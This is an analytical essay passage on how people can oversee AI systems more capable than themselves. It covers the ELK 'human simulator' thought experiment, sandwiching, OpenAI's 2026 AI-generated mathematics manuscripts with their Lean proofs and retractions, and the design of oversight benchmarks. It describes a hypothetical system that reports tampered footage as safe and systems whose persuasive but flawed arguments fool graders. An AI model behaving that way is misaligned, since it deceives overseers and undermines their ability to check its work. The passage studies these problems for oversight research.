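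Training the system to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, may not make it report honestly, because people can provide correct answers only for cases they understand. Two kinds of system would do well on those cases. One, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, honestly reports what it has worked out. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The human simulator would report that the diamond was safe whenever the tampering was good enough to fool people.

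Sandwiching can partly deal with this problem. On a chemistry question, the experts' answer key would expose a system that only repeats what a physicist would believe, but not one that repeats what chemists believe when the chemists are wrong.

Christiano and colleagues also consider whether people could learn what to look for. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. Someone planning to tamper with it thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that they were exploited and concludes that the camera is fine. The observer would have understood the exploited weakness but didn't think of it. AI assistants could help by checking all hundred.

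Assistants could also do science on people's behalf and teach them the results. Christiano and colleagues object that training a model on data may be a cheaper way to gain some kinds of knowledge than doing science. For example, a future model that predicts how proteins fold might cost much less to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. People who could afford only the first model would have accurate predictions without the explanations.

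Christiano and colleagues' argument is a thought experiment about the worst case. They reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail, so the argument doesn't show how often overseers will be in this position. It does give a good reason to doubt that overseers can always look up what they are missing.

This is only a partial defence of trivia-heavy sets. Somebody knows the answer to an exam question, and the overseer at least knows what the question is. The hummingbird question from Humanity's Last Exam may still be useful practice if the number of tendons is not online, because the overseer has to decide whether to believe an unsupported claim from a system that may be guessing. A trivia question that a search can answer in a minute doesn't provide this practice.

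Kenton and colleagues think superhuman systems will probably differ from people in many abilities, including mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They give no detailed argument for this, but it is easier to defend than the claim that such systems will lead mainly in inference, given how much current systems already know. They conclude that tests should include several kinds of gap, not only hidden information. Of the differences they list, creativity may cause overseers the least trouble, at least in mathematics, because a person may be able to easily check a short proof even if they would never have found its key idea.

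### Judging OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026, mathematicians had to judge a large body of AI work on problems that people had not solved. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group on how to release them. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and each published result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

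Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. An overseer can run the check without following the proof, so checking a long inference in these results is almost as easy as looking up a fact. This is an important exception to the critics' argument. But Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

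OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch explains in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The blogger thezvi says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three belonged to a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs.

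A single wrong sign can ruin a long argument, as Barnes and Christiano feared. In this case somebody found the error within a day, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show how many other errors readers have missed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

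A Lean proof also leaves some things for people to judge. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

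The computer can check that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code. Someone who knows the subject still has to check that those definitions express the original problem and that the paper describes the same argument as the code. Formal proof can therefore remove much of the reasoning gap while leaving a knowledge gap.

OpenAI has handled a third claim differently. In late October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether to release it. The committee first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct. Until the proof is released, other mathematicians face an information gap because they can't read it, even if they would be able to follow the argument.

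### Facts about who found what

Judging whether an AI system made a discovery on its own can also depend on private facts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research on the Navier–Stokes problem. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also notes.

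To settle the dispute, an outsider would need to see the mathematicians' unpublished work and OpenAI's records of what the model received. Neither the published literature nor a Lean proof contains this information, and understanding the proof better wouldn't supply it. The dispute is between people and a company, so it is an imperfect example of overseeing an AI system, but an overseer deciding whether a system's result was new would need the same kinds of records.

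The mathematics cases can't show which gap will matter most in other fields. Pure mathematics suits the critics' argument unusually well because a reader who knows the definitions and earlier theorems has, in principle, everything needed to check a proof. In medicine or biology, a conclusion may depend on an experiment that only one laboratory has run. Few claims in those fields have proofs that a computer can check, so overseers would often have to judge both the facts and the inference themselves.

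### More work than people can read

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found just reading the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

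If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 of those results had no Lean proof. A referee who spent a working week on each would need more than four years. At three hours of computing per result, the model would need 27 days, or much less if it worked on many at once. The week per result is only a rough guess, since a specialist might dismiss some papers in minutes and spend months on others.

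The amount of work would be a problem even for an overseer who matched the system in knowledge and reasoning. It also makes the other gaps worse, because a hurried reader checks fewer steps and looks up fewer facts. Readers may start to judge by presentation instead. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Judging by presentation is a reasonable way to save time, but it would fail with a system that wrote well and reasoned badly.

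Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The list could help overseers choose what to check. If the model's failures were mostly in one branch of mathematics, for example, its successes there would deserve closer checking.

An overseer with hundreds of answers to judge could not spend as long on each as GPQA's non-experts did, and GPQA did not test such a time limit.

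### What a better stand-in would vary

A better stand-in for future oversight would let researchers change these difficulties separately. They could compare facts that are easy to find online with facts that appear only in a document they control. They could lengthen an argument while keeping its subject fixed. To study volume, they could give non-experts either one answer or ten to judge in half an hour, and compare how many errors they catch.

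Researchers could also test whether overseers know what to ask. Most question sets tell the overseer which point is in dispute. To remove that help, researchers could give non-experts a complete plan or report with one serious fault that a specialist would notice, and record whether they ask about it. Some versions should have no fault, since otherwise an overseer could do well by objecting to everything.

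Epoch AI's essay on the end of classic reasoning benchmarks says that these tests use only text, take experts a few hours at most, are easy to grade and cover tasks at which experts beat AI. It recommends building new tests that lack at least one of these features. Some of these would suit oversight research.

Adding images would be the least useful change for overseers at present. Epoch AI labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems when each part first appeared in the instructions. The top models scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour, so people checking the answers would be overseeing a system less capable than themselves at this task.

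Longer tasks are more promising. Epoch AI suggests long runs of card games and large software projects, such as writing a C compiler that works as well and as efficiently as commonly used ones. A compiler can contain far more code than an overseer has time to read, but researchers can still test whether it works. They could therefore study long inference and volume together while still having a trusted answer.

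Epoch AI has also collected mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. An overseer who could run the program would not need to judge the solutions, so researchers would have to withhold it and use it only to mark the overseer's decisions. The program would then replace the experts in sandwiching, so the problems could be harder than any expert can solve.

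Once an unsolved problem is solved, later models may learn the published solution. Epoch AI plans to correct for this in its benchmark of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by leaving out those solved before a model's training data ends. It also warns that these problems are not a representative sample of mathematics.

OpenAI's manuscripts could provide another test, because the company keeps earlier versions public after it corrects them. Researchers could show mathematicians from neighbouring fields either the original version of a faulty paper or a sound paper on a similar topic, and ask whether the main proof holds. The sample would be small, because only 17 manuscripts were withdrawn or revised in the first days and not all of the revisions fixed a proof. Participants could also look up the corrections. Researchers would first have to confirm that a sound paper's Lean code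 matches its text, as the Navier–Stokes case shows.

Tasks that are hard to grade more closely resemble much of the work people will want from advanced systems, such as policy advice or research plans. Epoch AI recommends using processes in which people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human contestants' solutions. Other possibilities include submitting papers to conferences or articles to law reviews.

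Human grading is less reliable than a program, and mistakes in the grades hide real improvements in oversight. Suppose overseers say whether each answer is right, and they are correct on a share a of the questions. If the official verdict is wrong on a share e, and these errors are unrelated to the overseers' own, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Let e be 0.15, about the share of answers in Humanity's Last Exam that experts dispute. A method that raised true accuracy from 70% to 75% would then appear to raise it from 64% to 67.5%. Researchers would need more than twice as many questions to detect the smaller gain with the same confidence.

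In practice, the grader's and the overseer's errors may well be related. If a persuasive but flawed argument fools both of them, the overseer gets credit for accepting it. A method that made systems more persuasive would then look like an improvement in oversight. Graders who work from a separate solution, without seeing the system's argument, would be less likely to be fooled this way, but unsolved problems have no such solution.

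Experts can also change their minds after a result has been announced. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, consisted of ten unpublished research problems that leading mathematicians took from their own work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI first claimed six solutions and later withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. A researcher who had used the original list as an answer key would have marked an overseer wrong for rejecting the withdrawn proof.
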